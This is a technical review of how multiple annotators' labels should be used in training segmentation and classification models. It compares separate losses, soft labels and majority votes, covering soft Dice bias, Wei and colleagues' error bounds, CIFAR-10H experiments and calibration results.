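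This affects any measurement of size. If the mean mask covers a fraction v of the image, the best prediction can cover anything from v² to the whole image, and Nordström and colleagues showed in 2022 that no narrower bounds are possible. If an object's expected area is 10% of the image, the prediction could cover as little as 1% or as much as 100%. It covers the whole image if every pixel has the same 10% chance of belonging to the object.

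Real annotations are less extreme, but the bias is large for some structures. The same researchers used scans of 19 patients in which five experts had outlined nine pelvic structures, and calculated the best Dice mask for each structure. For the bladder, the volume of this mask averaged 1.00 times that of the mean mask. For the neurovascular bundles, which are small and hard to see, the average ratio was 1.27. Keeping only the pixels that at least half the experts had marked, as one would after training with cross-entropy, gave a ratio of 0.78 for the bundles.

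When the calculation was repeated on 1,018 lung scans with four experts each, the best Dice mask for a nodule averaged 1.43 times the expected volume, and the largest ratio was 4.00. With four experts, a ratio of 4 is possible only if exactly one of them marked each predicted pixel. All these figures describe the prediction that soft Dice rewards most when the composite target is the experts' average, and a trained network may fall short of that prediction.

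Bertels, Robben and colleagues (2019) tested trained networks on four medical tasks in *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias*, and found the bias in the tasks with high uncertainty, even though soft Dice improved the Dice scores. A longer follow-up, *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias of soft Dice* (2022), is more favourable to the loss. Adding up the probabilities from a cross-entropy network gives the correct volume on average, but the volumes from soft Dice were less scattered and did better on relative measures. Recalibrating the volumes on the training set reduced the remaining bias for both losses. The follow-up also found that stronger models leave less uncertainty, so with them soft Dice may be acceptable even for measuring volume.

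### Repairing soft Dice for soft labels

Averaging the masks does not make a model trained with ordinary soft Dice reproduce the annotators' disagreement. Wang and colleagues' simplest example is one pixel with a label of 0.5. Without squares in the denominator, the score for a prediction p is p/(p + 0.5), which is 0.5 when p matches the label and 0.67 when p is 1. For a single pixel labelled 1, 0 and 0, this version of the loss leads to a prediction of 1 with either separate losses or averaged labels, so Yang's contrast between 1 and 1/3 depends on the squares in the denominator.

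The squared variant does have its best value where the prediction equals the label, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which it performed worse. They propose two replacements called Dice semimetric losses. The one they recommend is

loss = sum of |p − t| / (sum of p + sum of t)

with each sum taken over all pixels. It is zero only if the prediction matches the label everywhere. In the lesion example, training on the mean mask would now give 1 in the core and 1/3 in the rim, with a total area of 30.

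For masks of 0s and 1s, the new loss is identical to soft Dice. This makes it easy to adopt, but it also means that training with a separate loss for each mask works exactly as before. In the lesion example, the separate losses still lead to an area of 10. On a single pixel labelled 1, 0 and 0, they still lead to 1, while the composite label now leads to 1/3. The new loss therefore makes training on a composite label do what its users expect, and in the one-pixel case the two designs now give different results, which they did not under soft Dice.

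### Yang's segmentation experiments

A fair test of the two designs would train the same network twice on the same masks, once with a separate Dice loss for each target and once with a single Dice loss on the targets' mean, and keep everything else the same. Yang's experiments do not include this comparison.

Yang's bicycle-lane study, *From Theory to Practice* (2025), comes closest to using the method as described. Yang drew four faulty masks for a single street photograph, each missing part of the lane and including some other surface, then trained a U-Net, a common segmentation network, on that photograph for 700 passes. The loss was half Dice and half cross-entropy, and the printed formula appears to average four separate Dice terms. Yang did not do a second run with Dice on the mean mask, so the study does not compare separate losses with one composite label.

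Yang's scoring method would also have hidden most of any difference, because the overlap score counts only pixels on which all four masks agree. The reported counts add up to 1,333,622 pixels, while the original photograph has 1,523,200, which suggests that the score ignored about 12% of the image. The targets conflict on those pixels, so the choice of design matters most there. Training and testing on one photograph also gives no information about new images. Yang presents the study as a proof of concept and acknowledges that the sample is too small to generalise from.

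Two earlier studies used far more data. *Handling Noisy Labels via One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to find *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in microscope images of tissue. The first target was a set of rough polygons that enclosed nearly all the bacteria along with much else. The second target marked only the dark spots with sharp edges inside those polygons. This target missed some bacteria but included fewer false ones. There were 30,132 training images and 10,432 test images. The F1 score, which for masks is the same as Dice, was 42.7% after training on the polygons, 62.8% on the second target and 67.6% on both.

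Using both targets clearly improved this measure over using the finer target alone, mainly by raising recall (the share of marked bacteria that the network found) from 58.0% to 66.4%. But the loss was cross-entropy with equal weights, which makes training on separate targets equivalent to training on their composite. A single mask with 1 for the fine detail, 0.5 for the rest of each polygon and 0 outside would have given the same gradients. The study therefore measures the value of a second target, not of separate losses. The gain may also be somewhat overstated, because the test scores came from the same two kinds of target, and a false mark counted against the network only if it fell outside the polygons.

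Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning with Diverse Noisy Samples*, had a better test set, with separate, more careful labels. They trained networks to outline breast tumours using labels from two pathologists, one of whom included many areas without tumour while the other left out many areas with it. The pathologists had labelled different images, so each image's second target came from a network trained on the other pathologist's labels. Their method raised F1 over learning directly from the faulty labels, from 73.3% to 78.8% on 79 biopsy images and from 58.1% to 70.2% on 121 images of tissue removed in surgery. Adding the second targets to nine existing methods for handling faulty labels also raised F1 on both tasks.

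This is the strongest evidence in Yang's work that several imperfect targets can be better than one. But the loss was again an equal mixture of two cross-entropies, so the gain on biopsies and the larger gain on surgical tissue cannot support the advice about Dice.

### Sampling one annotator at a time

Some researchers compare merging the masks with picking one annotator's mask at random. If the program picks again at every training step, this amounts to training with separate losses, but with noisier steps. *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (Lemay and colleagues, 2022) makes such a comparison. According to *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023), it covered random sampling, the average of the masks, and STAPLE, which merges masks according to each annotator's estimated reliability. If the loss is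 a form of Dice, comparing random sampling with averaging isolates the choice between separate losses and one composite label. With cross-entropy, the same comparison would test only the effect of sampling noise.

The review also describes a 2018 experiment in which Jungo and colleagues compared training on unmerged masks with training on the majority vote, STAPLE, the area that all annotators marked and the area that any of them marked. Merging made the networks' estimates of their own uncertainty worse. The experiment did not test the mean mask, so it provides little evidence about merging that preserves the proportion of votes.

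Wang and colleagues report a comparison that does include the mean mask. They used QUBIQ, a collection of seven medical segmentation tasks with 24 to 55 cases and three to seven annotators each. Their loss was three-quarters Dice semimetric loss and one-quarter cross-entropy. These are the averages over the seven tasks, all in per cent:

| Training target | Dice against the majority vote | Dice across agreement levels | Calibration error |
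|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.80 | 72.99 | 0.57 |
| One random annotator | 76.30 | 75.59 | 0.57 |
| Mean mask | 77.31 | 77.00 | 0.38 |
| Weighted mean mask | 79.85 | 76.59 | 0.29 |

The score across agreement levels is the average of nine Dice scores, each computed after thresholding both the prediction and the mean mask at the same level, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, here taken from the majority vote. The weighted mean gives less weight to annotators whose masks differ from the majority vote.

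The comparison of one random annotator with the plain mean comes closest to testing the two designs, and the mean did better on all three measures. Whether the comparison isolates the choice between designs depends on how annotators were sampled. Drawing a new annotator at each step would approximate training with a separate loss for each target, but keeping the same annotator for each image throughout the run would mean training on a single imperfect mask per image.

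Even on the first reading, the mean mask's advantage is fragile. It had the higher Dice score on five of the seven tasks, but almost all of its one-point average lead came from two of them, a brain tumour task with 32 cases and the kidney task with 24. On another brain tumour task, random sampling was ahead by 1.2 points. The scoring also favours merging, because every measure compares predictions with a merged mask, either the majority vote or the mean. Per-target training aims for a high average score against the individual annotators, but none of these measures includes that score.

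In the brain tumour task with the large lead, which had the most disagreement, the ranking of the training methods depended on the reference used for scoring. Against the majority vote, the network trained on the majority vote scored 58.6%, compared with 52.4% for the mean mask and 48.9% for random sampling. Across agreement levels, the mean mask scored highest at 55.1%, followed by random sampling at 49.2% and the majority vote at 38.7%.

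## Replacing several labels by their majority vote

Under cross-entropy, training on separate labels is the same as training on their mean, which is a soft label. A majority vote replaces that mean with a hard label, which changes the objective. Voting removes many wrong labels from the training data, but it also removes information about how much the annotators disagreed.

### How much noise a vote removes

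Suppose a yes/no question has a correct answer, and each of K annotators independently gets it wrong with probability ε, the noise rate. If K is odd, the majority is wrong whenever more than half of the annotators are, which has probability

sum over j from (K + 1)/2 to K of C(K, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(K − j)

Here C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick the j annotators who make the mistake. For three annotators the sum is 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, because either two of them or all three must be wrong. Three labels that are each wrong 20% of the time therefore give a majority that is wrong 10.4% of the time. At a noise rate of 40%, the majority of three is still wrong 35.2% of the time, and adding annotators helps only slowly:

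| Noise rate of each label | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 9 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 15.4% |

If the noise rate of a yes/no label is above 50%, majority voting increases it. Three labels with 60% noise give a majority that is wrong 64.8% of the time. With more classes, a vote can still help because the errors are split among several wrong classes. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a vote of three with random tie-breaks lowers the noise rate from 60% to 52%.

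A vote also ignores how common each class is. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on the noise within which a majority vote recovers the labels optimally, and these limits depend on the class distribution. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and three doctors each err independently 20% of the time. A majority yes is right only about 4% of the time when one doctor disagrees, and about 39% of the time when all three agree.

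Real annotators do not err independently. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, which has three crowdsourced labels for each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Measured against the original clean labels, the three sets of labels are wrong for 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% of the photographs, and their majority vote is wrong for 9.0%. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the majority vote would be wrong for about 6%. The published percentages also imply that all three annotators gave the same wrong label to about 240 photographs, compared with about three under the same assumptions. People tend to confuse the same pairs of classes. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), which covers a related set of photographs, the second most popular label for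 a cat was often dog, and for a deer it was often horse.

The shortfall is larger for speech. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used 6,902 recordings of Italian speakers acting one of seven emotions, each judged by five listeners. A single judgement matched the acted emotion 66.4% of the time, and the listeners' most popular choice matched it for 79.1% of the recordings. If the listeners' errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong emotions, the most popular choice would match for about 92%. Some recordings are hard for every listener, and collecting more votes doesn't solve that problem.

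### What a vote discards

A 2 to 1 vote and a 3 to 0 vote produce the same hard label, although the unanimous vote is much stronger evidence. If each label is wrong 20% of the time and the two answers are equally common, a unanimous vote is right 98.5% of the time. A split vote is right only 80% of the time, no better than one annotator, because the dissenting label cancels one of the other two.

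The labels are split on 48% of the items in this example. These items account for 9.6 of the 10.4 percentage points of error that remain after voting, but the vote makes them look as certain as the unanimous ones. A soft label preserves the difference by giving the majority label a target of 2/3 on split items and 1 on unanimous ones. These targets aren't the probabilities that the majority is right, which are 0.80 and 0.985, but they do push the model less strongly toward the majority label on split items.

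### Wei and colleagues' error bounds

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, tried to work out when it is worth voting. They compare the average loss over K separate labels with the loss on a single merged label. Their measure is the excess risk, which is how much higher the trained model's average loss on correct labels is than that of the best available model. They split it into two parts:

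excess risk = (trained model's loss on correct labels − its loss on noisy labels) + (its loss on noisy labels − best model's loss on correct labels)

The first part is the distribution shift, the difference between scoring the model on correct labels and on the noisy labels it learned from. It can be no larger than the noise rate times the range of the loss, meaning the largest possible loss minus the smallest. (Cross-entropy has no largest value, so for the bound to apply someone has to keep the model's probabilities away from zero.)

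The second part is the estimation error, which arises partly because the training set is finite. Its bound has one term for the flexibility of the model, a second that repeats the bound on the distribution shift, and a third equal to the range of the loss times

√(2 · log(1/δ) / (η · N))

where N is the number of items and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor η stands for the extra information in several labels. It is 1 for a merged label, and for K separate labels it is

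η = K · log(1/δ) / (2 · (log((K + 1)/δ))²)

Labelling the same N items K times gives less information than labelling K · N different items, so η is much smaller than K. To derive the formula for η, Wei and colleagues divide the labels into K groups with one label per item, bound the sampling error in each group, and then bound the error of the average over the groups. The squared logarithm comes from requiring all the group bounds to hold at once. Where the formula gives less than 1, they replace it with 1 because, they argue, extra labels cannot reduce the information.

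Adding up the bounds and cancelling the terms that both designs share gives their Theorem 3.4. The total bound is smaller for separate labels if and only if

α / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / (2N))

where α is the noise that voting removes, that is, the noise rate of the separate labels minus that of the vote. Separate labels therefore come out ahead when voting removes little noise, when η is large and when there are few items. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should keep labels separate if the noise is high or the labellers are few.

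The theorem only partly supports the claim about noise. For three labels on a yes/no question, α equals ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε). This falls from 0.096 at 20% noise to 0.048 at 40%, but it is also close to zero when the labels are almost perfect.

The part about few labellers does not follow from the theorem. Whatever the value of δ, η can't exceed K / (8 · log(K + 1)), which is below 1 unless each item has at least 27 labels. With fewer labels, η is 1 and the two designs have the same sampling term, so the bound is smaller for the vote whenever voting removes any noise. Wei and colleagues base their conclusion on a plot of the left side of the condition against K, but they plotted its approximate order of growth instead of its exact value. Their similar theorems for two losses designed for noisy labels use the same η, so they have the same problem.

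Theorem 3.4 also compares upper bounds, and the design with the smaller bound can have the larger error. With a very large dataset, 20% noise and three labels per item, a flexible model trained on the separate labels with cross-entropy gives the correct class a probability of 0.80, and one trained on the vote gives it 0.896. Both models predict the correct class every time, yet the bound for separate labels is larger because their noise rate is higher. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds may not describe individual cases, and test their conclusion with experiments. In later theoretical work, Cheng, Asi and Duchi compare the errors themselves as the amount of data grows.

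### Experiments with simulated annotators

Wei and colleagues first simulated annotators by randomly changing the correct labels in small datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive. On two datasets with six and ten classes, small networks trained on separate labels consistently did better than networks trained on merged labels. On two yes/no datasets, merged labels tended to do better. The researchers' explanation is that voting removes more noise when there are only two classes.

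One of the yes/no results goes against their rule. On the breast cancer data with three labels and 40% noise, which should suit separate labels, accuracy was 92.1% with separate labels and 96.1% with the vote. We can learn little from the other yes/no dataset, German, because 70% of its cases belong to one class. A model that always guessed that class would score about 70%, and the scores are mostly between 60% and 75%.

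The results on CIFAR-10 with simulated noise are clearer. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for cross-entropy and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes:

| Noise rate | Vote of 3 | 3 separate | Vote of 9 | 9 separate | Vote of 49 | 49 separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.21 | 92.52 | 93.54 | 93.35 | 93.40 | 93.40 |
| 40% | 89.09 | 90.61 | 93.18 | 92.70 | 93.44 | 93.13 |
| 60% | 81.85 | 87.00 | 89.88 | 90.70 | 93.40 | 93.17 |
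| 80% | 20.94 | 61.47 | 70.91 | 79.61 | 89.09 | 90.04 |

The rule holds here. Separate labels have a large advantage when noise is high and labels are few, but the advantage shrinks or slightly reverses as labels are added. At 80% noise, three annotators choose three different classes for about 70% of the photographs. For those photographs, a vote with random tie-breaks keeps one label and discards two, and voting lowers the overall noise rate only to about 78%. The network trained on the vote therefore gets one label per photograph, which is almost as noisy as each of the three labels the other network gets.

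These experiments therefore support the advice better than the theorem does. The theorem's multi-class version has the same η, and its bound is smaller for the vote at all four noise rates with three or nine labels.

Wei and colleagues also simulated annotators whose errors depend on the photograph and differ from one annotator to the next. With 15 labels and 80% noise, a plain vote reached 58.0%, separate labels reached 74.2%, and a vote weighted by each annotator's estimated reliability reached 80.1%. So when a plain vote does poorly, a weighted vote may still do better than keeping the labels separate.

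These figures are the best test accuracy each network reached at any point in training. A developer without the correct test labels could not identify that point, and the figures don't reflect any accuracy a network later lost by memorising wrong labels.

### CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-10H

For real annotators, Wei and colleagues used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-10H. The second covers CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs, and according to *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) its labels come from 2,571 people who labelled 200 photographs each, or about 51 labels per photograph. The noise rate is below 10%, about half that of CIFAR-10N. With cross-entropy, the accuracies in per cent were:

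| Dataset | Labels per photograph | Majority vote | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 3 | 89.52 | 89.77 |
| CIFAR-10H | 3 | 80.86 | 76.75 |
| CIFAR-10H | 9 | 80.73 | 80.91 |
| CIFAR-10H | 25 | 81.79 | 80.78 |
| CIFAR-10H | 49 | 81.66 | 80.81 |

Wei and colleagues take the first row as evidence for separate labels when noise is high and labellers are few. They ran t-tests, which give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two designs were equally good. A small p-value, usually below 0.05, is a reason to reject the assumption that they are equal (the null hypothesis). The paper reverses this rule when it states that all the p-values for CIFAR-10N are above 0.05, "indicating that we should reject the null hypothesis", and it ranks separate labels first.

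A test comparing separate labels with the majority vote on CIFAR-10N gives p = 0.708, so there is no evidence of a difference. The test used only three accuracies per design, one for each loss function. The paper calls it a paired test, which would compare the designs within each loss function, but the published statistic matches an unpaired test. A paired test on the same accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.29, which is still far from significant.

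Only the advantage of merged labels on CIFAR-10H is significant. Comparing the majority vote with separate labels gives p = 0.033 with fewer than 15 labels and p < 0.001 with 15 or more, where the majority vote leads by an average of 1.4 percentage points. These p-values are probably too small, because the test treats the nine accuracies for each design as independent although they come from the same photographs and overlapping labels.

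Majority voting's lead with fewer than 15 labels also comes mostly from the runs with three labels, where separate labels scored about four points lower for every loss function. With nine labels, the two designs were level. Having few labellers therefore did not favour separate labels on this dataset, at least when the labels were mostly right.

Wei and colleagues call the separate method "soft-label" when they describe the experiments on real annotators. The cross-entropy results therefore show only the effect of reducing vote shares to a single class, and are not evidence against merging itself.

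### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies that compare soft labels directly with majority votes report mixed results for accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that soft labels gave higher accuracy, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found. Over ten runs, their networks averaged 86.9% accuracy with soft labels and 85.7% with the majority vote. The spread between runs was about one point, and an unpaired t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.01. Both studies used about 50 labels per photograph, so details of the training seem to determine whether soft labels come out a point ahead or a point behind on this dataset. Mixup, a common technique that trains on blends of two images, reached 88.2%, so it made at least as much difference as the choice of label.

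Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained networks, also with ten runs per setting. Their photographs were 1,103 from CIFAR-10H, selected to include many on which people disagree. A lower KL divergence from the annotators' distribution is better:

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority vote | KL divergence, soft labels |
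|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, selected | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

The difference in accuracy is significant only for ChaosNLI, while the differences in KL divergence are significant for all three datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The mean over the three datasets is 20%.

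For the Italian recordings, Giordano and colleagues likewise found that training on the full distribution of votes barely changed which emotion the model ranked first, but brought its probabilities closer to the listeners' answers, especially for ambiguous recordings. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, the held-out loss against the annotators' answers was 0.728 for the majority vote and 0.510 for soft labels, a much clearer gap than in accuracy. There is fairly consistent evidence that voting harms predicted probabilities, but only weak evidence that it harms accuracy, except where the labels are very noisy and few.

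### When the test labels are also majority votes

Accuracy requires one correct answer per test item, and in many datasets that answer is itself a majority vote. This can hide a real difference between the two designs, or create a false one. Suppose 55% of people would answer yes to some question and the test label is the majority vote of three people. The label will be no 42.5% of the time, so even a model that always predicts the more popular answer will score only 57.5% on such items. Accuracy also depends only on the model's top class. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.55 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99, so accuracy doesn't measure the main thing that soft labels change, which is the predicted probabilities.

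Ties make the problem worse. When two emotions tied, Giordano and colleagues used the one that came first in their numbering of the classes as the label, so a model that chose the other was marked wrong. Ties occurred in 145 of the 1,380 test recordings. Models trained on the listeners' top choice matched the test label for 92.3% of the unanimous recordings but only 48.4% of the tied ones. Models trained on the full votes followed the same pattern.

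Each speaker had been told which emotion to act, so the recordings also have a label that does not depend on votes. Giordano and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods depended on which labels were used for testing. When the models were scored against the acted emotion, those trained on the acted emotion did best. When they were scored against the listeners' top choice, models trained on the acted emotion, the top choice or the full votes performed much closer to one another, and none had a general advantage.

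A model trained on majority votes may gain an advantage if the same kind of vote supplies the test labels, because it can learn the annotators' shared mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* describes one dataset where the training and test labels are both majority votes, and another where only the test labels are. The first is FER+, a set of faces labelled by expression, so accuracy on it partly measures how well a model imitates the voting procedure. The second is CIFAR-10H, where the models tested had been trained on CIFAR-10's original labels.

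Scoring systems against the full distribution of votes can change their ranking a great deal. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes a 2023 competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators per tweet. The team that ranked first against majority labels came between 14th and 16th when the organisers scored against the distribution of labels.

Another response is to test only on items with high agreement, where the correct label is fairly certain. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) does this to evaluate classifiers trained on soft labels. This removes most of the doubtful test labels, but also the items on which soft and hard training labels differ most. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested Arabic comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. Testing only on the unanimous comments would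 have shown the harm from soft labels but missed the benefit.

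## How the choice affects calibration and robustness to a wrong model

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the items it gives a 0.7 probability of being "yes" should be "yes". Training on majority votes makes probabilities too extreme, especially when there are many annotators. But it can still help keep the predicted classes correct when the model makes false assumptions about how people answer.

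### Annotators who share one rule

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse a deliberately simple case. Each input x is a list of numbers, and each question has the answer yes or no. All m annotators share one linear rule, which is a list of weights. Multiplying each number in the input by its weight and adding up the results gives the margin. The sign of the margin determines the correct answer, and its size determines how often annotators give that answer. In the logistic version, each annotator independently says yes with probability

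1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

At a margin of 0 this is a coin toss. At 0.85 about 70% of answers are yes, and at 3 about 95% are.

The developer has n inputs with m yes-or-no answers each and estimates the weights by logistic regression, which fits a rule of this form by minimising cross-entropy. One version trains on all the answers and the other only on each input's majority vote. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, training on all the answers is the same as training on their mean, which is each input's share of yes answers. The results for "all labels" therefore apply to both separate losses and soft labels.

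The direction of the estimated weight vector determines which inputs the model classifies as yes, and its length determines how confident the model is. Doubling every weight changes no predicted class but moves every probability closer to 0 or 1. Cheng and colleagues treat an error in the direction as classification error and an error in the whole vector as calibration error.

### Why votes lead to overconfidence

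A model trained on majority votes predicts how often the panel says yes rather than how often a single annotator does. If 60% of annotators would answer yes for some input, the majority of a 25-annotator panel says yes 84.6% of the time, and the margin (the log-odds of yes) is 4.2 times too large. If 80% would answer yes, the majority says yes 99.96% of the time, and the margin is 5.7 times too large. Changing the length of the model's weight vector scales all margins by the same factor, so training settles on a compromise between these different factors.

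For inputs with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, Cheng and colleagues prove that the weights become too large by a factor proportional to √m, where m is the number of annotators. The constant is about 0.9. If we round it to 1, 25 annotators make the weights five times too large. The model then gives yes a probability of 0.88 when 60% of annotators would say yes, and 0.99 when 70% would. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because training converges to these oversized weights as the data grow. The model's probabilities are roughly right for whether a majority of 25 annotators would say yes, but users of a model rarely want to know that.

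A developer cannot fully correct the length of the weights from the votes alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for any length and any number of annotators, some response curve produces exactly the same pattern of votes. The votes of three confident annotators can therefore look identical to those of 25 hesitant ones. Even when the developer knows the curve and the number of annotators, m, the length becomes harder to estimate as m grows, because nearly every vote becomes predictable. A developer who kept the separate answers for even a small held-out set could correct the length, since in this model voting does not distort the direction of the weights.

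### How quickly the predicted classes improve

With either kind of training, the estimated direction converges to the correct one as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed number of inputs, the estimate varies between datasets, and adding annotators reduces this variance. With Gaussian inputs, a correct model and m annotators, the variance falls as 1/m when training uses all labels and as 1/√m when it uses votes. Ignoring constants, 25 annotators reduce the variance to 1/25 of its single-annotator value with all labels and to 1/5 with votes, about the same reduction that five annotators give with all labels.

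Voting loses this information because a vote helps locate the boundary between yes and no only if its outcome is in doubt. With 25 annotators, chance typically moves the share of yes answers by about 10 percentage points, so the outcome is in doubt only if the underlying share is fairly close to half. With m annotators, the fraction of inputs that close to the boundary is proportional to 1/√m. Cheng and colleagues also show that no other method of learning from the votes can improve on this rate.

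The loss depends on how common borderline inputs are. Let the share of inputs whose probability of a yes lies within ε of one half shrink in proportion to ε^β. Gaussian inputs have β = 1, and a larger β means fewer borderline cases. The variance with votes then changes as

m^(−(2 − β)/2)

When β is near 0, the labels for most inputs are nearly random, and majority voting does almost as well as keeping all the labels. At β = 1.5, voting with 25 annotators reduces the variance by a factor of only 2.2. Above β = 2, adding annotators makes the estimate worse, because almost every vote is correct and some boundary separates the training data perfectly. Logistic regression can then keep increasing the weights without reaching a best value. Keeping all the labels therefore helps most on easy problems.

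### When the model of the annotators is wrong

A misspecified model makes false assumptions about how the labels arise. Real annotators may differ in skill, for example, or make careless mistakes even on the clearest inputs, so that their answers do not follow a logistic curve. Cheng and colleagues work out the consequences for Gaussian inputs and yes/no questions. The direction still converges to the right one, but extra annotators no longer help in the same way. The values for m = 25 again leave constants aside:

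| | Variance, all labels | Variance, votes | Length of weights, all labels | Length of weights, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 1/m, or 1/25 | 1/√m, or 1/5 | correct | about √m, or 5, times too long |
| Wrong model | does not shrink with m | 1/√m, or 1/5 | wrong by a factor that does not grow with m | grows as √m |

With all labels, the variance is proportional to

mismatch + (annotator noise / m)

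More labels per input average out the random part of the annotators' answers, but not the mismatch between the true curve and the logistic one. The mismatch shifts the estimate in the same way however many people label an input, so only more inputs can average it out.

The logistic curve is also wrong for votes, even when it is right for single annotators. But as m grows, the votes become nearly certain and the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1 except in a shrinking band around the boundary, so the mismatch affects fewer inputs. This is why training on votes has the same slower rate of improvement whether or not the model is correct.

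These rates do not determine which method is better for a given number of annotators. Suppose all the other constants are 1. With a mismatch of 0.01, the variance at m = 25 is 0.05 with all labels and 0.20 with votes. Votes have lower variance only above about 9,800 annotators, so a slightly wrong model is not a reason to use them. With a mismatch of 0.2, the variance at m = 25 is 0.24 with all labels and 0.20 with votes, and votes have lower variance from 14 annotators upward.

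### Tests on birds and everyday objects

Cheng and colleagues first tested their predictions on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two similar species. Each photograph has 39 labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers used a pretrained network to reduce each photograph to 25 numbers, then fitted both models with labels from 1 to 35 annotators, repeating the experiment 100 times. Both models classified better with more annotators, but the one that used all labels had significantly lower classification and calibration errors. However, each model fitted 25 weights to fewer than 100 training photographs, far from the large samples that the theory describes.

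They then turned CIFAR-10H into ten yes/no problems, such as "cat or not". On the full dataset they saw little difference between the two methods, because every annotator gave the same answer on more than 80% of the photographs. With the original ten classes, annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of the photographs, according to *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* The two figures are compatible because annotators who disagree about whether an animal is a deer or a horse still agree that it is not a cat. If every disputed photograph split annotators between exactly two classes, about 87% of the yes/no questions would have unanimous answers.

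The researchers therefore kept only the 441 photographs on which at most 90% of annotators agreed, and reduced each photograph to 40 numbers. As with the birds, both methods improved with more annotators, but the one using votes improved less.

The largest experiment used CIFAR-10's 60,000 photographs with simulated annotators, who drew their labels from a pretrained network's probabilities. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to vary the annotators' expertise. Training on all labels gave a lower test error than training on majority votes or on labels merged by methods that estimate each annotator's reliability. But the model was correct by construction, and this is the case in which the theory predicts an advantage for using all labels.

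None of the three experiments used a deliberately wrong model, so the claim that votes are more robust rests on the mathematics. The two sets of real annotators are unlikely to follow a logistic curve exactly, yet training on all the labels still did better with their data.

### Calibration in neural networks

On calibration, the evidence from large networks agrees with the results from linear models with a few dozen weights. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured expected calibration error on CIFAR-10H, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.070 after training on majority votes and 0.019 after training on soft labels. Drawing a new single label for each photograph on every pass also gave 0.019, as expected, since this method has the same average objective as training on soft labels.

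Soft labels alone do not explain the gain. Label smoothing only reduced the calibration error to 0.060. Mixup, which had the highest accuracy in the comparison, had the worst calibration error, at 0.098.

Collecting several labels per item also corrects some mistakes in the original labels, which can look like a benefit of soft labels. To separate the two effects, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) collected about six new annotations for each of a set of handwritten digits and compared soft labels with the majority vote of the same annotations. The annotators disagreed about some digits from MNIST, a standard collection. On those digits, a small image network reached 69.8% accuracy with majority votes and 73.7% or 74.7% with soft labels, depending on how much weight "unsure" answers received. The test labels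 were MNIST's original ones, so they did not depend on the new annotations.

Pavlovic and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main benefits are better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results across training runs. They measured calibration mainly by the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution, because expected calibration error covers only the top class.

That measure is also misleading when the test labels are majority votes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a sentence pair that split annotators 62, 25 and 13%. A model that gives the top answer a probability of 0.62 matches the annotators exactly, but it counts as underconfident on this measure because its top answer always matches the majority vote. A model that gives the same answer a probability of 1 would look perfectly calibrated.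 Because this test favours training on votes, an advantage for soft labels is more convincing than an advantage for votes.

### Why the CIFAR-10H findings differ

On the same dataset, Wei and colleagues found that training on majority votes gave slightly higher accuracy than training on separate labels, most clearly with 15 or more labels per photograph. Their experiment differs from Cheng and colleagues' in its choice of images, its model and its scoring.

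Wei and colleagues did not select for difficult photographs. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* notes that the creators of CIFAR-10H removed participants who scored below 75% on easy images, partly to keep the noise low. The vote and the mean label are therefore nearly the same on most photographs. Cheng and colleagues also saw little difference before they selected contested photographs.

The models also differed. Wei and colleagues trained a whole network, which can adapt its internal features to individual photographs and their labels. Cheng and colleagues fitted one linear rule to 40 fixed features, which is much closer to their theory and has little capacity to memorise labels.

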